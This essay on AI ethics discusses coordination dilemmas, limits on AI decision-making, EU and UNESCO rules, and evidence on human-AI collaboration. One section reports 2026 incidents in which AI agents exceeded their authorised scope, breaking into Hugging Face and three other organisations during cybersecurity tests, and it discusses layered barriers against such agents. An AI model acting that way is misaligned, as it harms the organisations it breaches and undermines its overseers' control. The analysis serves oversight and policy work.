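Companies and governments can rarely use the excuse. Parfit pointed out that a nuclear engineer must not ignore a one-in-a-million risk of a component failing on a given day if there are many reactors with many such components. If an AI system gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a million, most users can ignore the risk, but a company whose system handles a hundred million conversations a day should expect it to give dangerous advice a hundred times a day. And when two states decide whether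 to automate their missile forces, each decision plainly matters.

So the no-difference problem mainly concerns ordinary users, which suggests that rules should target the few actors whose choices have large effects. *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, the closing chapter of a book on the ethics of AI, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that because much of the behaviour behind these harms is rational or "even just fun" for each user, ethics should deal less with private conduct and more with what society allows companies to build and sell. That seems like the right place to intervene, but citizens still need some shared idea of what they want the regulation to achieve.

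### When everyone needs the same rule

How much agreement people need depends on what happens if somebody breaks a rule. In a coordination problem, such as which side of the road to drive on, everyone gains from following the same rule, and nobody gains by breaking it while others keep it.

Parfit noted in his 1988 draft that even complete egoists can solve such problems if one option stands out. He imagined two rescuers who cannot communicate and must each choose one of three actions. They save nine people if both choose the first, ten if both choose the second or both choose the third, and nobody if their choices differ. They should choose the first, although it saves fewer people, because it is the only one with a distinct outcome and each can expect the other to notice this. But he added that this method fails if different options stand out to different people. It failed in an air accident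 over southern Germany, where one of the options was to obey a machine.

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. One was a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, and the other was a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots. Both had TCAS, an automatic system that detects nearby aircraft. When two aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. TCAS follows fixed rules and does not learn from data, but the crews had to choose whether to follow its instructions, as people do with AI.

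Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that part of German airspace. One controller was working two stations while his colleague rested, and he was also guiding a delayed airliner towards another airport. Maintenance work had disabled a visual alarm on his radar. It had also disabled the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. He noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS instructed them to climb, and the Boeing's TCAS instructed its crew to descend.

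The Boeing's crew followed the instruction from TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to follow the controller's order to descend. The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed either crew to do, so he repeated his order, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending. The aircraft collided at about 35,000 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

German investigators found that the controller had acted too late and that the Tupolev's crew had gone against the TCAS instruction. They also found that international rules and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory about what pilots should do. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even when a controller tells them the opposite.

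If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. The planes would probably also have missed each other if both crews had listened only to the controller, because the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. Following TCAS is the better rule, because it coordinates the instructions it gives the two planes and does not depend on a tired controller noticing in time. But either rule would have been much safer than having crews disagree about which to follow.

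Once such a rule exists, pilots have no reason to break it, so they do not need to share deeper values. They only need to know the rule and know that other pilots know it. The rule also settles one version of the question about copilots that *The Age of AI* left open, by requiring pilots to defer to the machine in one kind of emergency. But the agreement came late. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS, and around a hundred people were injured. The international rules were still unclear when the Tupolev took off.

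### When each would rather that others kept the rule

A social dilemma is harder, because each person does best by breaking the rule while others keep it. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) used six online surveys to study how people feel about one such rule. They surveyed a total of 1,928 people in the United States about driverless cars in situations where either the passengers or pedestrians must die.

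In one survey, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But when people imagined themselves in such a car with a family member, their median likelihood of buying it was 19 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that protects its passengers. A law requiring such sacrifices is the obvious solution, but people said they would be less likely to buy a driverless car under one, with a median likelihood of 21 compared with 59 without the law.

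A calculation shows why this is a social dilemma. Suppose each such accident involves one passenger and ten pedestrians, and everyone is equally likely to be any of the eleven. If all cars protect their passengers, a person involved in an accident has a 10 in 11 chance of dying. If all cars minimise deaths, her chance is 1 in 11. But her own car's setting affects her only when she is the passenger, and then the protective setting is always safer for her. So each person has a selfish reason to choose the protective setting, even though everyone is less safe when all cars use it.

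The surveys recorded what people said about imaginary accidents, and real cars rarely face such a clean choice between lives. People might also care less about this setting when they compare prices and buy a car. Still, the surveys cast doubt on whether a common ethic can consist of shared beliefs alone, since most respondents already agreed about what cars should do.

Parfit discussed several moral motives that could solve such dilemmas. If people are trustworthy, each can promise to do her part on condition that everyone else promises too, but in a large group somebody will usually refuse. If people dislike taking advantage of others, they will do their part once they are confident that enough others are doing theirs. But Parfit noted that this dislike cannot create that confidence by itself. People might get it from a law, inspections, or watching what their neighbours do.

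A common ethic would solve the dilemma once people held it, because holding it includes expecting others to comply. But publishing a list of principles doesn't make people hold it. AI laboratories that call for slower development but say they cannot slow down alone are in much the same position as the car buyers.

Legal enforcement can also do harm. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers might put people off driverless cars altogether. If those cars would prevent most ordinary crashes, the delay in adopting them could lead to more deaths than the law prevented.

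### When a uniform rule does harm

A rule that everyone should do the same thing can make matters worse when the danger is that everyone relies on the same system. For example, if all employers followed the sensible-sounding principle "defer to whichever system is most accurate", they would all screen applicants with the same system.

The harm that would result if every employer bought the same program does not show that any single employer should avoid it. Parfit mentions an old difficulty with the moral test "What if everyone did that?", which is that people would starve if everyone practised medicine, though there is nothing wrong with being a doctor.

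A common ethic would have to ask for variety instead, which raises the question of who should use the less accurate system. In the earlier example, the better shared screen wrongly rejects 100 of every 1,000 qualified applicants, half as many as an employer's own method. An employer that switches to its own method gives 80 of those 100 a chance but doubles its own mistakes. Most of the benefit goes to those applicants while the burden falls on the employer, so asking for variety can itself create a social dilemma. One solution is to divide the burden, for instance by having each employer review a small random sample of rejected applicants by another method.

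Variety is not always worth having. Suppose that two hospitals each see 1,000 women with breast cancer. The best program misses 10 percent of cancers, and the next best misses 12 percent, but its mistakes are independent of the first program's. If both hospitals use the best program, they miss 200 cancers. If one switches to the other program, they miss 220, and the variety does not benefit the 20 additional women whose cancers are missed. But if each woman gets a second reading at the other hospital, variety helps a great deal. Two readings by the same program still miss 100 cancers out of 1,000, while one reading by each program misses only 12, though doctors would have to investigate more false alarms.

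Variety among systems can help when the same person faces several decision-makers and needs only one of them to get it right. This is true of a job applicant but not of a patient with a single scan. Variety can also help when many systems failing on the same day would be much worse than their failing one at a time, as with banks. The principle that everyone should diversify would therefore be as crude as the principle that everyone should use the best system.

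### Laws, prices and local rules

Other remedies might achieve the same results with less agreement. Laws can resolve a social dilemma without changing anyone's beliefs, because a fine makes the selfish choice less attractive. Liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause, works well when a court can trace the harm to someone. It works badly for an applicant whom fifty employers rejected, since each employer made an ordinary mistake and had a normal error rate. The company that sold them all the screening tool is easier to hold responsible.

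Prices need even less agreement, since people respond to them whatever their values. A government could pay people to contribute to public knowledge, or charge more for a screening tool as its share of the market grows. But it would have to estimate how much harm each choice does, and nobody has good estimates for most of AI's effects. Existing prices may also encourage the wrong choices. Brian Boyd's essay *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024) cites the economist Daron Acemoglu and two co-authors, who point out that the United States taxes payrolls but not investment in software and robots, which favours companies that automate.

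Technical standards suit coordination problems, and the TCAS rule works much like such a standard. Standards are riskier where variety matters, because one that prescribes a method spreads that method's mistakes. A standard that limits the rate of errors and leaves the method open avoids some of this danger.

Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, showed that communities often manage shared resources without a central government or private ownership. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described fishermen at Alanya in Turkey who list their fishing spots, draw lots for them, and move to the next spot each day. The rule is easy to enforce because anyone who stays too long at a good spot is soon found there by the fisherman whose turn it is. Ostrom favoured many overlapping authorities, from villages to international bodies, that could each fit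 rules to their own conditions and learn from one another's mistakes.

Professions and online communities could manage some of the effects of AI in this way. A hospital's radiologists might take turns reading scans without AI so that they all keep their skills. But the successful communities Ostrom studied mostly knew who their members were and could see what each one took. The people who run a website cannot easily tell who has stopped contributing, or which contributors used a chatbot.

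Boyd's essay goes further and rejects the search for one ethic for everybody. He takes the word "Amistics" from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves*, where it means a culture's choices about which technologies to accept. The model is the Amish, who weigh each new device against their rule of life before adopting it. Boyd argues that people can decide what AI is for only if they share some idea of a good life, and that humanity as a whole does not share one. He thinks AI companies that claim to speak for everyone end up deciding which options people get to consider. He would prefer several AI systems that each draw on a single tradition, such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism.

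This proposal has two advantages. It would produce some of the variety that a shared system destroys, at least if the systems did not all come from the same underlying model. It would also make some dilemmas small enough to solve. Boyd observes that parents can more easily refuse a child a smartphone when the child's friends do not have one either, and a group of families can arrange that without persuading the whole country.

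But a community can control only what its own members do. If a village rejects AI, its young people will still apply for jobs in the city, where employers use the shared screen, and its doctors will still read research influenced by AI. A local rule also does little for members who disagree with it and cannot afford to leave. Most importantly, no village or country can protect itself from another country's weapons by refusing to build its own. Boyd recognises this, since he wants a complete ban on weapons that choose and kill human targets by themselves. As a more realistic step, he suggests that major powers could agree to let AI target tanks and planes but not people.

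The collision over Überlingen involved a Russian aircraft, a cargo plane registered in Bahrain, Swiss controllers and German airspace. If each country had made its own clear rule and the rules had differed, the crews could have followed them perfectly and still collided. Preventing this would have required a rule shared across borders, but the rule needed to cover only whether crews should follow the controller or the collision warning when the two conflicted. An agreement on autonomous weapons could be equally narrow, but it would be much harder to keep, because a state might gain by secretly breaking it.

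## Constraining AI: what it should not be allowed to decide or do

An agreement to limit AI has to specify which decisions AI systems may not make. These limits apply however competent a system is, so the reasons for them must still hold if the system improves. The most common complaints about AI systems are little help in finding such reasons, because they concern mistakes. If the objection to letting a program choose military targets is that it confuses farmers with soldiers, the objection no longer applies once the program can tell them apart.

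Writers mostly give one of four reasons for limiting what AI may decide or do: some decisions cannot be undone, someone has to answer for a decision, citizens have to authorise power over them, and people owe it to one another to make certain decisions themselves. Campaigners often do not separate these reasons, although each justifies different limits.

### Decisions that nobody can take back

The argument from irreversibility starts from the fact that every decision-maker sometimes makes mistakes. If a program issues a wrong parking fine, the driver complains, and the city refunds her and learns something about how reliable the program is. If a program wrongly launches a missile, nobody can correct the mistake, and the harm may exceed all the good the program did in years of correct decisions. So a person should have the final say over decisions that are both grave and permanent.

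Part of the difficulty is a lack of evidence. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in a million decisions, its testers need about three million trials without a failure. A large city might issue that many parking fines in a year or two, but nobody can collect such a record for the decision to respond to a nuclear attack, and simulations include only what their designers thought of.

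But human decisions are just as permanent, and no officer has a record of three million correct ones either. Doing nothing can also have permanent consequences. An implanted defibrillator decides by itself whether to shock a failing heart, and a patient who had to wait for a doctor's approval would die. Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that driverless vehicles must make split-second decisions to avoid accidents and have no time to consult a human controller. The argument is therefore strongest when waiting is safe, as it usually is when the alternative is starting a war. When delay is as deadly as a mistake, what matters is whether the person or the machine makes fewer mistakes.

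### Someone must answer for the decision

Ash Carter wrote the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons and later became US secretary of defense. In *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Carter (2022) recalls imagining himself on camera the morning after an airstrike had killed bystanders, explaining that "the machine did it". He thought people would rightly find this answer immoral.

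In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that nobody has enough control over a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory to bear responsibility for what it does. He called this the responsibility gap. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual tells the user what it will do, and she accepts responsibility by starting it. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. A learning machine fits neither case. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings, and a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors. Matthias did not conclude that people should give up learning machines, because he thought doing so was unrealistic.

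Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, drew that conclusion for weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. He argued that blaming the programmers would be unfair because they built it to make choices they could not predict, just as it is unfair to blame parents for what their grown-up children do. Blaming the commander would also be unfair, because the commander's orders did not determine the choice, and it is hard to see how anyone could punish the machine. Yet Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and that an army treats its enemies like vermin if no one can be held responsible for killing them.

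The argument assumes that responsibility requires control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) rejects this with the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car at that moment, but he is responsible because he knowingly took the risk. A commander who uses a weapon knowing what kinds of mistakes it can make is responsible for the same reason. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare such a commander to officers who arm children. A child soldier may be too young to be blamed for a killing, but the adults who gave him the gun are clearly responsible.

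Simpson and Müller also deny that someone must be to blame for every death. Suppose an engineer builds a bridge to the proper standard, and it collapses in a once-in-300-years rainstorm. Nobody is at fault, because the money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. They think the important questions about a weapon are how reliable it has to be and whether it distributes risk fairly. The second question is much harder for weapons than for bridges, because people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while civilians near a battlefield may gain nothing from the weapon that endangers them.

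According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, even a real responsibility gap might not matter much. A programmer can correct a faulty system without anyone being punished, and a funeral can honour a dead soldier without naming a culprit. The point about correction is good, but the one about funerals is weaker, because Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are also entitled to know why the soldier died and who was responsible.

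These replies refute the case for a general ban on letting learning machines make grave decisions. A gap in responsibility remains only where nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. But the replies depend on holding whoever deploys a system responsible for it, which is fair only if that person could find out what they were deploying.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats demanded "meaningful human control" over weapons before anyone had defined it precisely. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions, called tracking and tracing, that any system under such control must meet.

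A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If those reasons or facts had been different, its behavior would have changed appropriately. One of the paper's examples of failure is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It got the answers right, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

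The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably blame her for its effects. The condition is not met if one person has the technical knowledge and another accepts the blame.

Both conditions apply to a case like Sparrow's. Suppose an air force has a drone that finds and destroys tanks without further instructions. The crew of one tank climb out with their hands up, and the drone attacks them anyway. The commander would have wanted it to hold its fire, but it cannot recognise surrender, so it fails the tracking condition. It fails even when nobody surrenders, because the condition depends on what the drone would do if somebody did. Suppose also that the engineers know about this defect but think the commander alone is responsible for how she uses the drone. She accepts that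 responsibility, but she believes the drone can recognise surrender. Nobody both understands the drone and accepts responsibility for it, so it also fails the tracing condition.

The air force could meet both conditions without having anyone approve each attack. It could tell the commander about the defect and use the drone only against unmanned radar stations far from any people, where nobody could surrender. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists could have separate lanes. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. On this account of control, such a decision is sometimes unnecessary, and it is not enough if the operator misunderstands the weapon.

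Control of this kind does not guarantee good decisions. If the commander knew about the defect and sent the drone because she wanted no prisoners, the drone would be responding to her reasons, and it would be clear that she was the person to put on trial. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) describes the right kind of control as control that avoids responsibility gaps, and we should not expect such control to do much else.

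The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons count. A self-driving car could respond to the reasons of its passenger, who is late for work, or to those of the legislators who set the speed limit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have the car follow traffic law. That is sensible, but the idea of control alone gives no reason to put the legislators' reasons ahead of the passenger's.

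### Power that citizens have to authorise

A government that taxes, fines or imprisons people needs their authorisation, which in a democracy comes through elections and laws. Suppose a welfare office uses a program trained on past fraud cases to stop suspicious payments. The program stops payments to people who move house often, because frequent moves are linked to fraud in its training data. No law makes moving house often a ground for losing benefits, and no official decided that it should be one. The office is using a power that nobody gave it, and more accurate predictions would not authorise it to do so.

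Parliament could authorise the program, so concerns about legitimacy do not permanently rule out AI for any decision. Drivers accept fines from speed cameras, and the civil servants who would otherwise decide these cases are unelected and have their own hunches about who cheats.

It does limit what parliament can sensibly authorise. A speed camera enforces a limit that anyone can read on a sign. But if a law told the office to follow whatever the program recommended, the company that trained the program would in effect write the rules, and might change them with every update. For the authorisation to mean much, the law would have to state the grounds on which the program may stop a payment and let people appeal to an official who can overrule the program.

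### Decisions that people owe one another

Only the argument from dignity would permanently bar AI from making some decisions. On this view, deciding that a person deserves prison or may be killed means passing judgment on them, and they have a claim to be judged by someone who understands what it means to lose freedom or life. A machine without this understanding wrongs them even when its decision is correct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven name the Holy See among those who think it wrong in principle to give a machine control over life and death, however advanced the technology.

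Sparrow later argued that autonomous weapons either fail to convey respect for the enemy or convey disrespect. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to him, argues that weapons armies already accept are no different in this way. A gunner who shells a position twenty miles away knows nothing about the individual soldiers there. If he can still respect them, it is hard to see what respect is missing when a drone selects the target. A defender of dignity could answer that shelling is disrespectful too, but that would be an objection to modern war in general. The dignity argument is more plausible in courts and hospitals, which normally give people individual attention.

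Suppose senior judges review several thousand old criminal cases, spending a week on each, and a program's sentences match the ones they choose far more closely than the original sentences did. Unlike the original judges, the program also treats defendants of different races alike. A country that still insists on human judges will keep some people in prison longer than they deserve, and it will know roughly how many.

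If the claim to be judged by a human belongs to the defendant, he should be able to give it up. A defendant whose local judges are harsh on people like him might well prefer the program, and it would be odd to refuse him out of respect for his dignity. So dignity seems to support a right to a human judge but not a ban on the program.

A better argument for a ban is that a criminal sentence expresses a community's condemnation, and a program can calculate a sentence without condemning anyone. But a judge could condemn the crime in court and take the length of the sentence from the program. A more practical worry is that the senior judges may be wrong about what crimes deserve, and the program would then accurately reproduce their mistake.

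The harm done by a constraint is easier to see in triage, where doctors decide whom to treat first, because people mostly agree that survival matters. If 1,000 patients need intensive care, a hospital has room for 500, and the doctors' choices would save 400 people while a program's would save 430, then refusing to use the program would result in 30 more deaths. In general, the harm is the number of decisions, times the difference between the human and machine error rates, times the average harm of an error. It grows as machines improve, so a constraint that did no harm when people adopted it may do a great deal later.

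Müller's *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* applies this kind of reasoning to war and argues that autonomous weapons would probably reduce human suffering overall. That forecast depends heavily on which armies have the weapons and how they use them.

Defenders of constraint reply that people owe one another more than accurate decisions. A patient whom the hospital turns away should get an explanation, and someone should listen if the program has missed something important about him. But a doctor who doesn't rank the patients herself can still explain the program's decision, hear the patient's objection and have the hospital reconsider. Where a hospital can offer this, dignity is little reason to refuse the more accurate program. If a hospital had to choose, 30 deaths would be very hard to justify for the sake of a more humane procedure.

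### Three sets of limits as written

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics comes closest to a general rule about grave decisions. If a decision is hard to reverse or may be a matter of life and death, "final human determination should apply". A later paragraph adds that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". The first statement is based mainly on irreversibility. The second is based on accountability, since it follows a sentence about ultimate human responsibility. The words "as a rule" leave room for a defibrillator that uses AI to decide when to shock a heart, but they also let a government claim that its weapon is an exception. The recommendation is also not legally binding.

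Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

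This resembles the right to a human judge that a defendant could give up, so Article 22 rests largely on dignity. The exception for decisions authorised by law fits the argument from legitimacy. The word "solely" weakens the article, since a bank could pay a clerk to approve whatever its program recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made evasion harder in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it.

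Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits certain practices outright, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use it to predict, solely from a profile or personality assessment, that someone will commit a crime. Such predictions judge people by the type of person they resemble and ignore what they have done. The ban therefore seems to rest on dignity, and it would still apply if the predictions became more accurate.

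The Act's rule on live facial recognition in public places is based more on legitimacy. Police may use it only for a few serious purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, and only where national law allows it. They also normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

An amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. These bans also protect dignity, though they limit what AI may produce, not what it may decide. The amendment postpones the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

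These texts overlap little. If a program rejects a loan application by itself, Article 22 of the GDPR normally applies, but Article 5 of the AI Act does not prohibit the decision, and UNESCO's principle on life-and-death decisions does not cover it. If an employer's program reads workers' emotions, Article 5 prohibits it even when a manager makes every decision. Only UNESCO's principle covers autonomous weapons, because the AI Act excludes military uses. Governments that all say they want limits on AI may therefore have quite different limits in mind.

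### Limits that hold in practice

A constraint works only if the AI system stays within it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, both reported that their agents had acted outside their authorised scope. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September OpenAI shelved the planned release of another model after it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

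It is hard to write a rule that prevents this. Chai and Railton explain that people use agents because they cannot specify every step in advance, so they give the agent a goal and some constraints and let it work out the steps. An instruction that forbids one step may leave open another that does the same harm. A rule in a company's policy or an agent's instructions therefore constrains the agent only if something stops the agent from breaking it, even when breaking it would help the agent reach its goal.

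Carter describes how the United States combines such barriers for nuclear weapons. The bombs have coded locks, and anyone who moves or repairs one must have a second qualified person present. Even as secretary of defense, he was not allowed to be alone with a bomb.

Two independent barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts will fail together once in 10,000. But an agent that makes 10,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting past both at least once. If a single mistake in setting up a test disables both barriers, the second adds no protection. Developers therefore need to test whether their barriers fail independently, and to stop an agent after its first few attempts to get past them.

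The incidents also make it harder for developers to escape responsibility. The driver with epilepsy is responsible for the accident because he knew he might have a seizure. Developers now know that their agents may take unauthorised actions, so they cannot call the next such incident unforeseeable.

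## Partnering with AI: shared work and human oversight

Even an AI system that stays within its limits makes mistakes. The usual remedy is to have a person work with it, in the hope that each will catch what the other misses. People call this partnership but use the word for three different things.

"Partnering with AI" can mean dividing a task, as when a translator has a program draft a contract and writes the difficult clauses herself. It can also mean deciding jointly, as when a radiologist and a program both analyze a scan and she settles on a diagnosis after seeing the program's result. Sometimes it means a relationship like that between business partners, in which each side owes the other something and can complain if it doesn't get it.

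Someone who divides a task with an AI has to work out which parts the AI does better. Most of the research is about a harder question, which is whom to believe when a person and an AI make a decision together and disagree. Partnership also raises the question of whether both the person and the AI have moral claims. A program could be an excellent second reader of scans without having any.

### When two judgments are better than one

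Complementarity means that a human and an AI do better together than either does alone. This is a stricter standard than helping the human. A weak chess player will play better with advice from a strong program, but the program would probably play better still without her.

Suppose a doctor and a program each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about patients. The program is right about 90 and the doctor about 85, and both are wrong about 3. The other numbers follow:

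| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 78 | 7 |
| Doctor wrong | 12 | 3 |

Someone who always knew whom to believe would be right 97 times, missing only the 3 shared mistakes. Someone who tossed a coin at each of the 19 disagreements would, on average, settle half of them correctly and be right 87.5 times, which is worse than the program alone. Following the program every time settles 12 of the 19 correctly, so the doctor has to choose correctly in more than 12, or about 63 percent, to do better than the program alone.

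She can fall short by deferring to the program when it is wrong or by overruling it when it is right. If she rejects 3 of the 12 answers that only the program gets right, she must catch at least 4 of its 7 correctable mistakes to do better than the program alone. This gets harder as the program improves, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to overrule.

The possible gain also depends on how much the doctor's and the program's mistakes overlap, as it does with two programs that read the same scan. If the doctor were wrong about every question that the program gets wrong, and about five more, even someone who always picked the better of their two answers would be right only 90 times.

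### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians usually consider small.

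The combination fell short by 0.27 when people chose among fixed options, but came out 0.19 ahead when they created something, such as a text or an image. That gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but chance would not easily explain the difference between the two kinds of task.

Who was better at the task mattered even more. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 below the AI. One group of researchers tried the same set-up on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people reached 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing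 when to trust the AI.

These averages probably make partnership look slightly worse than it is. Researchers pick the better performer after seeing the results, but an organisation has to choose in advance. When two performers are about equally good, the one who comes out ahead has usually had some luck. The shortfall also varied over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

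Most of those experiments tested older programs that classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, with an effect size of 0.35, or 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so there may be errors. The researchers also excluded unpublished work, so the results lag behind the newest models.

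Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. This fits a suggestion in the 2024 analysis, which had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. But the experiments that divided the task may also have differed from the rest in other ways, so the newer comparison can't show how much dividing the task helped.

Researchers have also compared newer models with people on tasks that matter for supervising AI, such as detecting lies and spotting unsafe plans. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put 3,957 questions to groups of three paid online workers and to Anthropic's Sonnet. The groups answered 62.5 percent correctly and Sonnet 65.3 percent, but picking the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78 percent. This gap is large partly because the researchers chose tasks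 on which models do badly. Sonnet's mistakes also overlapped less with the groups' mistakes than with those of Google's Gemini, so in this test a group of people was a better check on Sonnet than Gemini was.

The gap proved hard to exploit. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic ways of choosing between the human and the AI answer, mostly based on how confident each was. On average, even the best method in each set-up scored 0.3 percentage points below the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. There was less to gain in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), where people were right and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions. Combining the two raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 percent.

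Findings in medicine are similar, though less certain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that doctors working with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, and they call the evidence preliminary. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies reached much the same conclusion about doctors and medical AI.

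### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong, and training may not prevent it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. One group received correct suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, serious errors. The second group's diagnostic reasoning scored significantly lower. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that the trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Because the comparison group received correct advice, part of the gap may reflect the benefit of that advice rather than harm from the errors.

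Shi and colleagues' results are more worrying because they compare groups that had AI advice with groups that had none. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, groups without advice were right 36.7 percent of the time. Groups that saw three candidate answers from the model, each with a short reason, were right only 20.6 percent of the time. They did better on the questions that Sonnet got right, so the overall scores hardly differed. Anyone who looked only at those scores would miss that the groups with advice corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors, and correcting errors was the reason to consult them. The researchers caution that they did not design these comparisons to establish cause and effect.

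People also reject good advice. Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, describe a study of radiologists who used a program called CheXpert. The program was more accurate than two-thirds of them, but access to its predictions did not improve their performance on average. They often overruled it when it was confident and followed it when it was uncertain. (David Autor is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and James Manyika is an executive at Google.)

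A general warning not to trust AI too much would not have helped those radiologists. It might have reduced automation bias, but it would also have led them to reject more good advice, because such warnings change how often people follow a program without helping them tell which of its answers are wrong.

Attention also becomes a problem when a machine acts by itself and a person only watches. In March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Parks (2025) recounts the investigators' findings in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact, but its designers had suppressed emergency braking and relied on the safety driver to intervene, and the driver was not paying enough attention. Like a pilot who stops watching the autopilot, the driver had deferred to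 a system that depended on human intervention.

### Human oversight as a legal duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets welfare benefits. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the oversight measures must be in proportion to those risks, the system's autonomy and the context in which it is used.

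Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, decide not to use the system at all, and stop it safely. They are expected to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The 2026 amendment postponed these duties, among others.

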